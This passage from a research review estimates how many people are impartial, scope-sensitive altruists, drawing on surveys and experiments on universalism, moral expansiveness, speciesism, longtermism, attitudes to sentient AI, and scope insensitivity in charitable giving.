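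The researchers also asked 6,591 Americans how much they had donated over the past year, and compared this with a score that combined their answers to the money task and a similar task about trust. For each additional dollar or trust point that people gave to strangers, they reported donating 4.9% less to local religious organisations and 0.9% less to local community groups, but 0.9% more to global charities. If anything, people who gave more to strangers donated less in total, though this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age and income. Universalists also reported having fewer friends and feeling lonelier.

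These are self-reports, and donors may misremember or exaggerate. They still matter for the joint share, which would be larger if impartial people also tended to be the most generous. On this evidence, universalists differ from other people in whom they give to but not in how much, so many of the 26% are probably no more altruistic than other people. The link between impartiality and helping was also weak in the global survey, where people who scored 50 were 6 percentage points more likely than people who scored 0 to say they had helped a stranger in the past month.

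Favouritism persists when the resources are real and nobody is watching. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) had 376 people at two German universities roll a die 60 times in private and hand out tokens according to a rule based on the results. Participants could break the rule undetected, and on average they did so to benefit their own group. The groups were based partly on which of two painters people preferred, so even a weak connection can produce favouritism when combined with others. People from a group that shared only one characteristic with the participants' own, such as the university, were treated no better than complete outsiders. These results are averages, so some participants may have followed the rule exactly.

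### Giving through the state

People may also be impartial with their own gifts but want their government to be less so. Athias and Ventelou tested this in *The Heart Has Reasons That Reason Cannot Understand* by asking a representative sample of French adults to divide €40 between a French national and a stranger, both living in France. Participants first divided the money as a personal gift, then said how the French state should divide €40 from its general budget, and finally €40 of healthcare spending.

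The same people gave the stranger about 10% less through the state budget than in person, and about 4% less through healthcare. The gap was larger among people who did better on a short reasoning test. Perhaps they thought harder about what a state owes its citizens, as opposed to what one person owes another. But everyone answered the three questions in the same order, so repetition could explain some of the drop.

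Private and state choices correlated at around 0.7, so people who were more even-handed in private also tended to want a more even-handed state. But people were less even-handed with public money on average, so a share estimated from private gifts would probably overstate how many want public money to go to strangers on equal terms. In a public goods game, where participants choose how much to contribute to a common pot, people who wanted a more universalist state contributed less than others who were equally universalist in private. They were no less prosocial on another measure, so Athias and Ventelou suggest that they see taxes as a substitute for voluntary giving.

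### Whom people defend when they vote

The universalist share is higher when researchers ask directly about voting. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) asked people in the US, France, Germany, Spain and the UK which group they defend when they vote. About 20% chose sentient beings (humans and animals), 22% chose humans, 33% chose their fellow citizens or Europeans, and 15% chose themselves and their family. The remaining 9% mostly chose their region or people who share their culture or religion. Taken at face value, these answers mean that 42% vote to benefit all humans or all sentient beings.

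That is well above the 26% who always split the money equally, even though the researchers asked only in rich Western countries, where average universalism is not unusually high. This is probably because choosing a label is easier than dividing money. A voter can sincerely say that she defends humans because she thinks her party's policies are good for everyone, without having considered a policy that would help foreigners but hurt her compatriots.

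The researchers did look at one such policy, their Global Climate Scheme. Polluting firms would buy emission permits, and the revenue would pay for an equal cash transfer to every adult in the world. They told respondents that typical people in rich countries would lose money, but 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported the scheme.

Some people might have said they supported the climate scheme to look good, so the researchers ran a list experiment. They showed people a short list of policies and asked only how many they supported, which kept their views on each policy private. A random part of the sample saw a list that included the climate scheme. Adding it raised the average count by 0.62, which implies that 62% supported it. When asked directly, 65% said yes, a difference that could be due to chance.

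The list experiment is good evidence that support for the scheme is sincere, but it doesn't show that the 42% are sincere universalists. People can support the scheme because they worry about the climate, and when asked an open question about its pros and cons, respondents mentioned the environment far more often than poverty. The researchers also didn't use a list experiment to check the answers about whom people defend.

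A donation lottery comes closer to testing impartiality. Respondents had a chance to win $100 and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to a person in poverty. This person was African for a random half of respondents and a fellow citizen for the other half. Europeans were equally generous to both. Americans gave Africans 3 percentage points less, a gap that came entirely from Trump voters and people who had not voted.

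Each respondent saw only one kind of recipient, so the lottery can't show which individuals are impartial. Average gifts could also be equal because similar numbers of people favour Africans and compatriots. And a poor African usually has much less than a poor European, so someone who gives both the same amount may be giving the African's need less weight.

### The same question in eleven countries

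Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, repeated the voting question in a survey of 12,001 people in the US, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and seven European countries. 45% chose humans (22%) or sentient beings (23%), and 32% chose their fellow citizens. This universalist share was 30% in Japan, 50% in Europe and 57% in Saudi Arabia. It was 59% on the left and 32% on the centre-right or far right.

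The Saudi figure isn't comparable with the others. In Saudi Arabia and Russia, the interview included an example question about whom people would mostly help if they were the richest person on Earth. That differs from asking whom they defend when they vote, and people may find it easier to be generous with money they only imagine having.

Another part of the survey casts doubt on how much the universalist answer commits people to. Respondents divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, one of which was public services in low-income countries. Fabre notes that a completely selfless universalist would give everything to the poorest countries. If all the 45% had done this, the average share for those countries would have been at least 45%, but it was 17.5%, slightly less than the 20% they would get from an equal split. So at most 17.5% of respondents can have given them everything,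 and the true figure must be lower, because 87% gave them something. Most of the self-described universalists therefore gave a good part of the money to other uses.

Respondents were more generous when they could use sliders to redesign the world's income distribution. Of those who completed the task to their satisfaction, 48% chose a distribution that would make them poorer. They were only about 27% of everyone surveyed, because 43% of the sample skipped the task. The choices also had no effect on anyone's actual income.

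Some economists score people's universalism by their vocabulary, counting words about care and fairness and subtracting words about loyalty and authority. When Fabre applied this method to respondents' answers to the survey's open questions, the scores correlated at just 0.03 with their answers to the voting question about whom they defend, so the two methods would classify largely different people as universalists. The answers to the voting question predicted support for global redistribution far better than the vocabulary scores did (0.37 against 0.05).

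Psychologists use the Identification With All Humanity scale, which Sam McFarland and colleagues published in 2012. Respondents rate how close they feel to their community, their compatriots and people all over the world, and how much they care about each. Since the ratings are separate, a warm person can give all three groups top marks. Researchers can correct for this by comparing someone's identification with humanity with what their other two ratings would predict. Even so, the scale measures attachment, not whether people give everyone equal weight. Someone can get a high score for humanity while loving their home town even more, and someone who feels equally distant from neighbours and foreigners gets a low score despite being impartial in their feelings.

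### Why an equal split is easy

All these shares are larger than the 14% of American online workers who scored 5 or more on both of Caviola's scales. Much of the gap comes from what the allocation task leaves out. For example, splitting the money equally costs the respondent nothing.

The economists designed it that way, and their model shows the consequence. Suppose that a person gives her own benefit a weight of 1 and the benefit of person *j* a weight of *α*<sub>*j*</sub>, and that each doubling of somebody's money does that person the same amount of good. The nearer person's share of the money is then

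*α*<sub>near</sub> / (*α*<sub>near</sub> + *α*<sub>stranger</sub>).

The split depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so a man who gives everyone else a weight of 0.001 splits the money equally and counts as a universalist. A woman who gives her friends a weight of 0.5 and strangers 0.4 gives her friend 56% and doesn't count, although she cares 400 times as much about strangers as he does. If each had $1,000 of their own to share with a stranger, the same assumptions imply that he would give $1 and she would give $286. Experiments with people's own money are needed to measure this difference.

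The task also makes the recipients equally well off. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate favouritism, because a respondent might otherwise give more to the stranger for being poorer. But much of the case for sending money abroad is that people there have far less. A respondent who splits the money equally between two people with the same standard of living hasn't shown that she would give more to a stranger who was much poorer.

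Respondents may not even imagine equal recipients. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, criticise the original American survey for specifying only that the recipients have the same income. The same sum buys more in Ethiopia than in the US, so an impartial American might give more to the American recipient to equalise the real benefits. Respondents might also picture a foreigner from France or Canada, since hardly anyone in Uganda earns an American income. The global survey avoided some of these problems by specifying the same standard of living, but it didn't adjust the gift for local prices.

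An effective altruist might respond to the price difference in the opposite way and give everything to the foreigner, because the money would do more good there. If she split the money equally in the two domestic decisions, her overall score would be 75, and she would not be among the 26%. The task can therefore miss some of the people that an estimate of the joint share is meant to count.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also point out that the stranger often belongs to the respondent's own group. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so when a Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the random American is probably Christian too. Suppose she would give the stranger half the money if he were Christian but only 30% if he weren't. She might reasonably give the random American 44% (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30) and seem much more impartial than she is. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne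 suggest specifying that the stranger is not a member of the group. They leave open whether better wording would change the results.

People may also split equally because halving is the usual way to be fair. Enke and colleagues asked Americans to divide money between two random strangers, with the total shrinking as the split became more equal. Nearly 70% still split it equally. When one recipient belonged to the respondent's own group, respondents split equally in only 27% of decisions, even though doing so no longer reduced the total. So the habit of halving isn't strong enough to overcome most people's group loyalties. Splitting equally between strangers also barely predicted who was universalist, with a correlation of 0.07.

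The researchers reasonably conclude that a taste for equality doesn't explain the differences between people, but it could still raise the number who choose exactly 50. Someone with a slight preference for her own group might choose an equal split because it sounds fair, especially on the telephone. In the global survey, where interviewers asked for an amount, half of all decisions were equal splits, compared with 27% in the American survey, where people moved a slider on a screen. The surveys also covered different countries and groups, so the format may explain only part of this difference.

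Finally, the task always has one recipient on each side, so it can't measure whether people care how many others they help. A scope-sensitive universalist and someone who splits equally out of a sense of fairness both score 50. They might answer differently if the choice were between one friend and a fund that would help each of ten strangers as much as the same money would help the friend. The universalist would want most or all of the money to go to the fund, while the person who splits equally might still give half to each side.

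## Measuring concern beyond people alive today

The recipients in the economists' money tasks are all living people, so an equal split doesn't show how someone would treat a pig, a person born in the year 3000 or a conscious machine. Impartial people can disagree about whether these beings have interests, but anyone estimating how many people are impartial has to decide which beings the definition covers. Researchers have surveyed attitudes to all three groups, but they have seldom asked the same people about all of them, and respondents seldom had anything at stake.

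### Thirty entities in four circles

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures concern for both humans and non-humans. Respondents place 30 kinds of entity in four nested circles.

| Circle | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Highest concern, with an obligation to ensure the entity's welfare and a sense of personal responsibility | 3 |
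| Outer | Moderate concern, with a much weaker obligation | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern and no obligation | 1 |
| Outside | No concern, which would be extreme or nonsensical | 0 |

There are three entities from each of ten categories: family and friends, the respondent's ingroup, outgroups, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, high-sentience animals, low-sentience animals, plants, and the environment. Total scores range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44. They put family and friends closest to the centre, then other people except villains, then animals and nature, and villains last.

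High scorers reported more willingness to make sacrifices. In one scenario, a dictator will wipe out a group, such as Africans, prisoners, chimpanzees or redwood trees, unless somebody volunteers to die instead. Respondents said how many members of the group would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. People with higher scores gave lower numbers, although the link was weak (a coefficient of 0.16) once Crimston and colleagues controlled for 17 other measures, including empathy and identification with humanity.

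The total is hard to interpret because people with very different moral concerns can get the same score. Someone who puts every person and animal in the inner circle but leaves out plants and ecosystems scores 72, as does someone who puts every person, plant and ecosystem there but leaves out all the animals. Someone who places all 30 entities on the fringes treats them equally but scores only 30, so the total can reflect how generously people rate the entities rather than how equally.

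The scale is especially bad at detecting moderate impartiality, which allows people to favour those close to them. Someone who meets that standard might put family and friends in the inner circle, all other people and animals in the outer circle, and everything else outside. That person would score 51, barely above average.

For *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) gave the scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.9, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Country explained only about 4% of the variation, so a typical national average was within about three points of the overall average. People who trusted others more scored higher, and people who saw a wide gap between rich and poor scored lower. Actual income inequality had no detectable relationship with scores.

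These results give a rough upper limit for one demanding definition, which requires putting all the people and animals in the inner circle. Anyone who does this scores at least 72, and if the totals follow a bell curve, only 2% to 3% of these students scored that high. Some of them will have reached 72 partly through their ratings of plants and ecosystems. The students were 22 years old on average and 63% were women, so the figure may not hold for all adults. Kirkland and colleagues also point out that the nested circles may lead people to rank the entities against one another, which would discourage them from putting everything in the middle.

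### Animals

In 2019, Caviola, Everett and Faber published a more direct measure, a scale of speciesism, meaning giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "animals always count for less than humans" or "it is acceptable to trade animals like possessions". Scores were stable over four weeks, correlated with racism and sexism, and predicted whether people chose to help animals. But someone can oppose trading animals and still give an animal's pain a small fraction of the weight they give a human's.

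Asking people to choose between lives shows more about how much weight they give each one. In experiments that Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom published in 2021, adults and children aged five to nine decided whether to save humans or animals. Almost all the adults chose to save one human even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's.

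Saving the human over the dog isn't necessarily partial, because a human may have more to lose by dying, and equal weight applies only to equal interests. In 2022, Caviola and other colleagues tested this explanation by describing animals whose mental capacities equaled or exceeded the humans'. Most participants still put the humans first. They gave more weight to individuals with greater capacities, so beliefs about animal minds explain part of the preference, but species mattered more. By the definition used here, most people therefore aren't impartial between humans and animals.

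A minority may give animals more weight. About a fifth of voters in the surveys from the previous section said that they defend sentient beings, and the expansive altruism scale includes a statement that suffering matters about equally whatever the species. Respondents can agree with either without putting animals ahead of anyone. Avoiding meat does take a small sacrifice. In a representative American sample from 2024, 2.5% of people were vegetarian and 0.5% were vegan. These figures are only a rough check, because some of these people will have had health or religious reasons, and some meat-eaters may care about animals in other ways. They suggest that far fewer than a fifth of people change what they eat out of concern for animals.

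### Future people

Several surveys find that between a fifth and a quarter of Americans care strongly about the distant future. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, used the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which asks about protecting future generations and how much present action can help them. Respondents rate seven statements from 0 to 100 for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. The study classed respondents as longtermists if they averaged at least 75 for the nearest date and no less for the later ones. Across six samples totalling 4,032 people, 24% qualified.

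None of the statements involves trading present welfare for future welfare, and Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might score highly if they did. In one of the study's samples, 693 respondents also placed future people in the four circles of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. The average points in the table show that the label guarantees little.

| Person living in | Longtermists | Everyone else |
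|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 years | 1.46 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 years | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 years | 1.35 | 0.59 |

On average, even the longtermists put future people between the fringes and the outer circle, and their concern declined with distance. In another sample, longtermists averaged 93 out of 100 on the beliefs scale but 59 when asked how far they felt obliged to help future generations even at some sacrifice today, compared with 31 for everyone else. The 24% think the distant future is important and that we can influence it, which isn't the same as giving future people equal weight.

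Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found a similar share with a later questionnaire. Across eight studies with 6,866 participants, about 20% showed concern that was both high and equally strong for near and distant generations. In one of the studies, 903 people answered questions about four dates between 100 and 10,000 years ahead, in random order. People who started with 10,000 years gave about the same first answers as people who started with 100 years. Scores were also close to the top of the scale. Perhaps most people care equally about both dates, or perhaps they agree with any appeal to protect future generations and pay little attention to the number of years. The five studies in *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) support the second explanation, because participants gave future generations less moral standing than people alive now.

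In a survey of 502 people in the UK, respondents said whether it is morally better to save one person today or some number of people who will exist 500 years from now. When the choice was between one person today and one future person, 48% chose the person today and 49% said the two were equally good. When the future group was 1,000 people, 43% chose the future group and were consistent in their other answers, while 18% consistently chose the one person today.

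These answers allow an estimate of how many people both didn't favour the present and preferred to save the larger group. Of the 218 people who consistently chose the thousand, 81 had preferred the present person when it was one against one. The other 137, or 27% of the sample, met both conditions, though a few of them favoured the future person, which isn't impartial either. The share in the whole population is probably lower, because the sample was young and 35% of those aged 55 to 64 stuck with the one person today.

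When the same people rated general statements, they tended to agree both that future generations matter equally, morally, and that we should prioritise people in need now. Someone could consistently hold both views, for example if they doubt that help will reach the distant future. But many respondents probably just agreed with whatever sounded reasonable.

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in a survey of 3,619 people in the US, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Respondents rated twelve principles about future generations from 0 to 6, where 5 means "appropriate". All twelve averaged between 4.7 and 5.2. The principle closest to impartial, scope-sensitive altruism, that we should maximise the total well-being of present and future people, averaged 4.84. Keeping nature and society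 clean for future people had the highest average.

Respondents then imagined that their government wanted to raise taxes to combat climate change, and ticked every principle they would find persuasive as a justification. The principle about total well-being was ticked by 23%, compared with 37% for a clean environment and 34% for avoiding harm to future people. Among those who found nothing persuasive, 18% mentioned tax when explaining their answer, compared with 3% of the others. Many of those who found nothing persuasive had rated the principles favourably, so Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that they objected to the policy rather than the principles. This distinction matters less for counting altruists, because altruism requires being willing to make sacrifices.

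The same reluctance appeared in a survey of 403 college-educated Americans who had just read an argument for helping future generations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.8 for the statement that people in the distant future matter just as much as people alive today. They averaged 4.3, just above neutral, for paying five percentage points more in tax to benefit only future generations.

How researchers ask can also change the share a great deal. *Responsibility to future generations* reports that in European surveys from 1988 and 2008, between 25% and 79% of people cited concern for future generations as a reason to protect the environment. In one survey, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in another, people chose from a list of reasons.

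### Artificial minds

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans about the moral status of AI since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from a representative sample of 1,099 adults in late 2024. Of these, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't, and 38% were unsure. Two thirds supported a ban on developing sentient AI. This is weak evidence of moral concern for AI, because supporters might want to spare AI systems from suffering or to protect humans from AI.

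Questions about how to treat sentient AI are more informative. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found in the 2023 survey that 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. People can respect AI while giving up almost nothing, but legal rights would restrict what they can do with their machines. Even the 38% may not favour giving AI's interests the same weight as humans', since many people support some legal protection for animals they eat.

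Concern for AI looks much lower when the question doesn't specify that the AI is sentient. The 693 people who placed future people in the four circles also placed three kinds of technology and AI, which averaged 0.44 points out of 3. Many respondents may have thought these systems have no feelings. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 44% of 767 members of the public gave emotions the highest rating as a reason for a being to deserve moral consideration, compared with 25% for intelligence. Someone who believes today's machines can't suffer, but would give equal weight to one that did, is still impartial.

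People may also spare a machine without caring about its interests. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI. On average, they harmed it in only about 1.8 of three rounds, even though they didn't think it was sentient. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. To find out who is impartial towards artificial minds, researchers would have to tell participants to assume the AI can suffer, then test whether they would make sacrifices to help it.

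### Adding the groups together

People who care more about one distant group tend to care more about others, but the correlation is only moderate. Among the 403 college-educated Americans, valuing people on the other side of the planet correlated at 0.63 with valuing people in the distant future. In one of Syropoulos and colleagues' samples, concern for future people correlated at 0.40 with total concern for present-day entities. Longtermists in the sample of 693 showed slightly more concern than others for human outgroups (1.74 points against 1.53) and for animals and nature (1.74 against 1.51). In a smaller sample, the difference in total concern was too small to detect.

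The sample of 693 people allows a rough estimate of how many include every group, because each person rated all the groups using the same set of circles. Suppose a person includes a group if they give it an average of at least 2 points, which corresponds to the outer circle. Across the sample, the averages were 1.57 for human outgroups, 1.56 for animals and nature, 1.02 for future people and 0.44 for technology and AI, with standard deviations between 0.65 and 0.78. If the ratings follow bell curves, 26% of people include outgroups, 27% animals and nature, 10% future people and 0.8% technology and AI. Each row of the table shows the share who include that group and all the groups above it, under three assumptions about how the ratings are related.

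| Groups included | Unrelated | Correlated at 0.4 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human outgroups | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| And animals and nature | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| And future people | 0.8% | 3.5% | 10% |
| And technology and AI | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The middle column is the most plausible, because 0.4 is close to the one correlation that the researchers report between such ratings. If the correlation is 0.4, adding animals and nature cuts the share by about half, and adding future people cuts the remaining share by 70%. The last row is the least reliable, because most ratings of AI must be close to zero and a bell curve fits such ratings badly. More people may have rated AI highly than the curve implies, but even if 4% of people included AI, only about 0.8% would include all four groups.

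Some of the overlap could come from people who rate everything generously, in which case the true shares are lower. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Pauketat and colleagues gave their AI survey to 1,510 Prolific users, who were more liberal and better educated than the representative sample but expressed less moral concern for AI. Demographic differences explained only about 4% of this gap in concern, so reweighting a Prolific sample to match the population wouldn't necessarily correct it.

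The bar of 2 points is also low for impartiality, since the same respondents gave family and other ingroup members an average of 2.86. If impartiality requires equal weight for animals and future people, the share is therefore probably below 3.5%. The drop in the last row, however, mixes people who would disregard a suffering machine with people who doubt that one exists, and only the first group fails the definition.

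## Measuring sensitivity to the number helped

Someone can put strangers, pigs and future people in the inner circle of the Moral Expansiveness Scale and still care no more about saving a thousand of them than about saving ten. Researchers test for scope sensitivity by varying the number helped and measuring how much people's answers change.

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, write the relationship as

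*R* = *X* × *N*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *X* is a person's response to one victim, *N* is the number of victims, and *R* is the response to all of them together, for example in money. The exponent *b* measures sensitivity to the number. The table shows what someone who would give $5 to help one person would give to help more people, for different values of *b*.

| *b* | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people |
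|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $15.81 | $50 |
| 0.1 | $5 | $6.29 | $7.92 |
| 0 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| −0.1 | $5 | $3.97 | $3.15 |

When *b* is 1, helping ten times as many people is worth ten times as much, so the hundredth life counts as much as the first. The definition of scope sensitivity used here requires only a *b* above 0, but a very low *b* makes little practical difference. Suppose a man with a *b* of 0.1 can save either two acquaintances or a hundred strangers. He values saving a hundred people just under 1.5 times as much as saving two, so if he cares 50% more about an acquaintance than about a stranger, he will save the two acquaintances.

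A negative *b* means that people respond less as the number grows. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) argues that people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but that the same life loses its value for them when it is one of many in a tragedy. He had earlier proposed a curve with a negative exponent to describe how compassion collapses when many people suffer.

A person's exponent can change with how the numbers are presented. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment on how large people perceive the death tolls of wars to be. The exponent was 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as bad. When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99.

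A British Academy article describes a model in which people's usual low sensitivity to the number of deaths comes from experience. Most deadly events kill few people, and we judge a death toll by comparing it with others we know of. We remember many tolls between 10 and 20 but hardly any between 10,010 and 10,020, so ten extra deaths affect our judgment less when the toll is already high. The model predicts that sensitivity varies between countries with different histories of disaster, so a value of *b* from one country may not hold in another.

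### Payments that hardly change

In the best-known test of scope sensitivity, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Caviola and colleagues report that the amounts were about the same. Even if people had offered 10% more for the largest number than for the smallest, *b* would have been only about 0.02. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) found something similar in Ontario, where, according to Schubert and Caviola, people offered little more to clean up every polluted lake in the province than to clean up those in a single region.

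The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to one identified person than to people who appear only as statistics. The standard real-life example is Jessica, a girl who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and attracted more than $700,000 in donations. Research on the effect suggested that large numbers could even reduce giving. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave less to an identified victim when the appeal included statistics about the wider crisis. Teaching people about the effect also reduced their gifts to the identified victim, without increasing their gifts to statistical victims.

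These findings now look doubtful. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a failed one by Maier and colleagues. Identifiability explained essentially none of the variation in their results, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3%. Schubert and Caviola note that several other studies of the effect have also failed to replicate. But these failures don't show that donors are scope-sensitive. If donors give as much to one named child as to thousands of unnamed children, *b* is zero instead of negative.

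### A limited budget or a warm glow

People who offer the same amount however many are helped may still see a moral difference between the options. A woman with $50 to spare might think that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times better than saving 2,000, and still offer $50 for either because she can't afford more.

People may also pay for the pleasant feeling of having helped, which economists call a warm glow. If $50 is enough for the full glow, a man will offer $50 however many birds it saves. Kahneman and Knetsch called such payments "the purchase of moral satisfaction". The man may agree that saving more birds is better, but the number doesn't affect what he does. A count of scope-sensitive altruists should therefore include the woman and probably exclude him, even though they gave the same answer.

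Another problem with questions about donations is that a gift may help the same number of people however many are in need. If a mosquito net costs $10, a $50 gift buys five nets whether 2,000 people need one or 200,000. A donor who cares only about how many people she protects has no reason to give more in the second case. Dickert and colleagues point out that most research on victim numbers assumes that an extra dollar does the same good regardless of how many people are in need. On that assumption, a perfectly scope-sensitive donor could give the same amount in both cases, and the formula suits an individual donor less well than a government that could help everyone. This defence doesn't apply to the lakes, because people were asked to pay for cleaning up all the lakes in the question.

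Experiments on a technique called unit asking fit this distinction. Hsee and colleagues (2013) first asked people what they would give to help one person, then what they would give to help the whole group. They expected people who had just named an amount for one person to scale it up for the group in order to be consistent. In the original experiment, people offered roughly $15 for one child, and others who were asked only about the group offered roughly $18 for 20 children, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.06. Asking about one child first raised donations to the group by 0.88 standard deviations. The research blog Data Colada reports two replications in which it raised them by less (0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations). In both replications, unlike in the original, people offered clearly less for one child than for 20.

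Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, tested whether the technique makes people scope-sensitive or just more generous. They also tried a version that raised the number of people step by step until it reached the full group. In four studies with 2,045 participants, donations didn't rise with the size of the group. Unit asking raised donations by about the same amount for small groups as for large ones.

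In a fifth study, with 537 participants, Maier and colleagues used contingent valuation, a method that asks what people would pay for a benefit that isn't for sale. People were scope-sensitive whichever way the researchers asked. So similar participants can look insensitive when deciding on a donation but sensitive when valuing an outcome. Perhaps donors decide what they can spare and give little thought to the size of the problem. The bird and lake studies show that valuation questions don't always produce sensitivity either.

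### The same lives in a larger crisis

A limited budget can't explain insensitivity when every option costs the same. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used such options to study psychophysical numbing, the tendency to value a fixed number of lives less when more people are at risk. The curve with a *b* of 0.5 shows how this could arise. If a disaster's badness is the square root of its death toll, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 removes 13.1 units of badness (44.7 − 31.6). Cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 removes only 1.6, so saving a thousand lives seems about eight times as valuable in the smaller disaster.

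In one experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane to various refugee camps. The plane would keep 1,500 people alive each day in any camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.5 for camps of 11,000 refugees and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

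In another experiment, 54 students were asked directly whether it was better to save 4,500 lives in the small camp or the large one. Nearly all had just confirmed that the numbers were equal, yet 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large camp and 42% had no preference. Few mentioned practical considerations that could have been good reasons to choose the small camp, such as a lower risk of riots over scarce water or of people catching cholera again. Only one student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the large camp.

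Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the US and the UK. The result of the experiment with the planes replicated twice, once with an effect about as large as the original and once with one less than half that size. In the other experiment, people compared each refugee programme with unrelated projects before answering the direct question. The original result did not replicate in any of three attempts, and on average people now preferred to save lives in the *larger* camp. So people react to the number at risk, but the direction of their reaction depends on the format of the experiment.

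These experiments test whether people ignore a number that shouldn't matter. A student who has no preference between the camps passes, but he hasn't shown that he would rather save 9,000 lives than 4,500. Testing that requires options that save different numbers of lives.

### Comparing options side by side

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a medical charity. Three institutions each wanted $10 million to treat a disease, and the diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. On a separate page for each disease, the students wrote down the smallest number of lives the grant would have to save to be justified. Only 28% gave the same number every time, while 65% required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. In that 65%, the median student required the same $10 million to save 9,000 lives for the disease with the fewest deaths and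 100,000 for the one with the most.

The same students then ranked three treatments described together. One would save 10,000 people (67% of those at risk), another 15,000 (9%), and the third 20,000 (7%). This time 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and 16% ranked them by the proportion.

Schubert and Caviola attribute the difference to whether people have something to compare with. Someone who has never considered how many lives $10 million should save can't easily tell whether 5,000 is a lot, but can easily see that a treatment that saves 20,000 is better. However, only the ranking task told the students how many lives each treatment would save, so the comparison alone may not account for the whole improvement. In ordinary life, requests for help usually arrive one at a time, so people seldom get to compare them.

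Many people choose to help fewer people even when they see two options side by side. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people at the University of Vienna how a charity should divide money in a village with a food shortage. Their test statistic implies that 31 of the 41 preferred aid that rises in proportion to the number of hungry people, which is a *b* of 1. The same people then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247. Of the 36 who answered, about 24 chose to feed the 102. Only ten people in the whole sample had not preferred proportional aid, so at least 14 people preferred it and then chose the project that saved fewer lives. But the difference was only three lives, and some of them might have switched if it had been fifty.

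People favor saving the larger group much more consistently when it includes everyone in the smaller one. When Schubert and Caviola asked about a donor who could save either a small group or a larger group that included it, most participants said it would be wrong to save only the small group. But when the choice was between two malaria charities helping separate groups of children, most said it was fine to give to the less effective one, even though the other could save ten times as many. Much of the apparent indifference to numbers could therefore be reluctance to turn some people away because others are more numerous, which is close to Taurek's position.

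### Choosing a charity

Berman and colleagues (2018) found that people treat charity as a matter of taste. Most said they would use objective measures of quality to choose investments, medical treatments and mobile phones, but would rely on personal feeling to choose charities, restaurants and art. In another of the studies, participants read that independent evaluators had rated arthritis research the most effective, heart disease research the next most effective, and cancer research the least. Participants preferred them in the opposite order, with most choosing cancer research and only a small minority choosing arthritis research.

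Most participants did think that the president of a research centre should put arthritis first. So they understood the ranking, but they didn't think a donor had to follow it. Many would probably count as scope-sensitive if they were managing somebody else's budget, like the health minister in the first section.

Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020) propose that donors feel free to ignore impact because they have little to gain socially from giving effectively. Other people can easily see that someone has given $1,000, but not how much good it did, so praise depends on the size of the gift. If this is right, donors' insensitivity comes more from weak incentives than from an inability to grasp large numbers.

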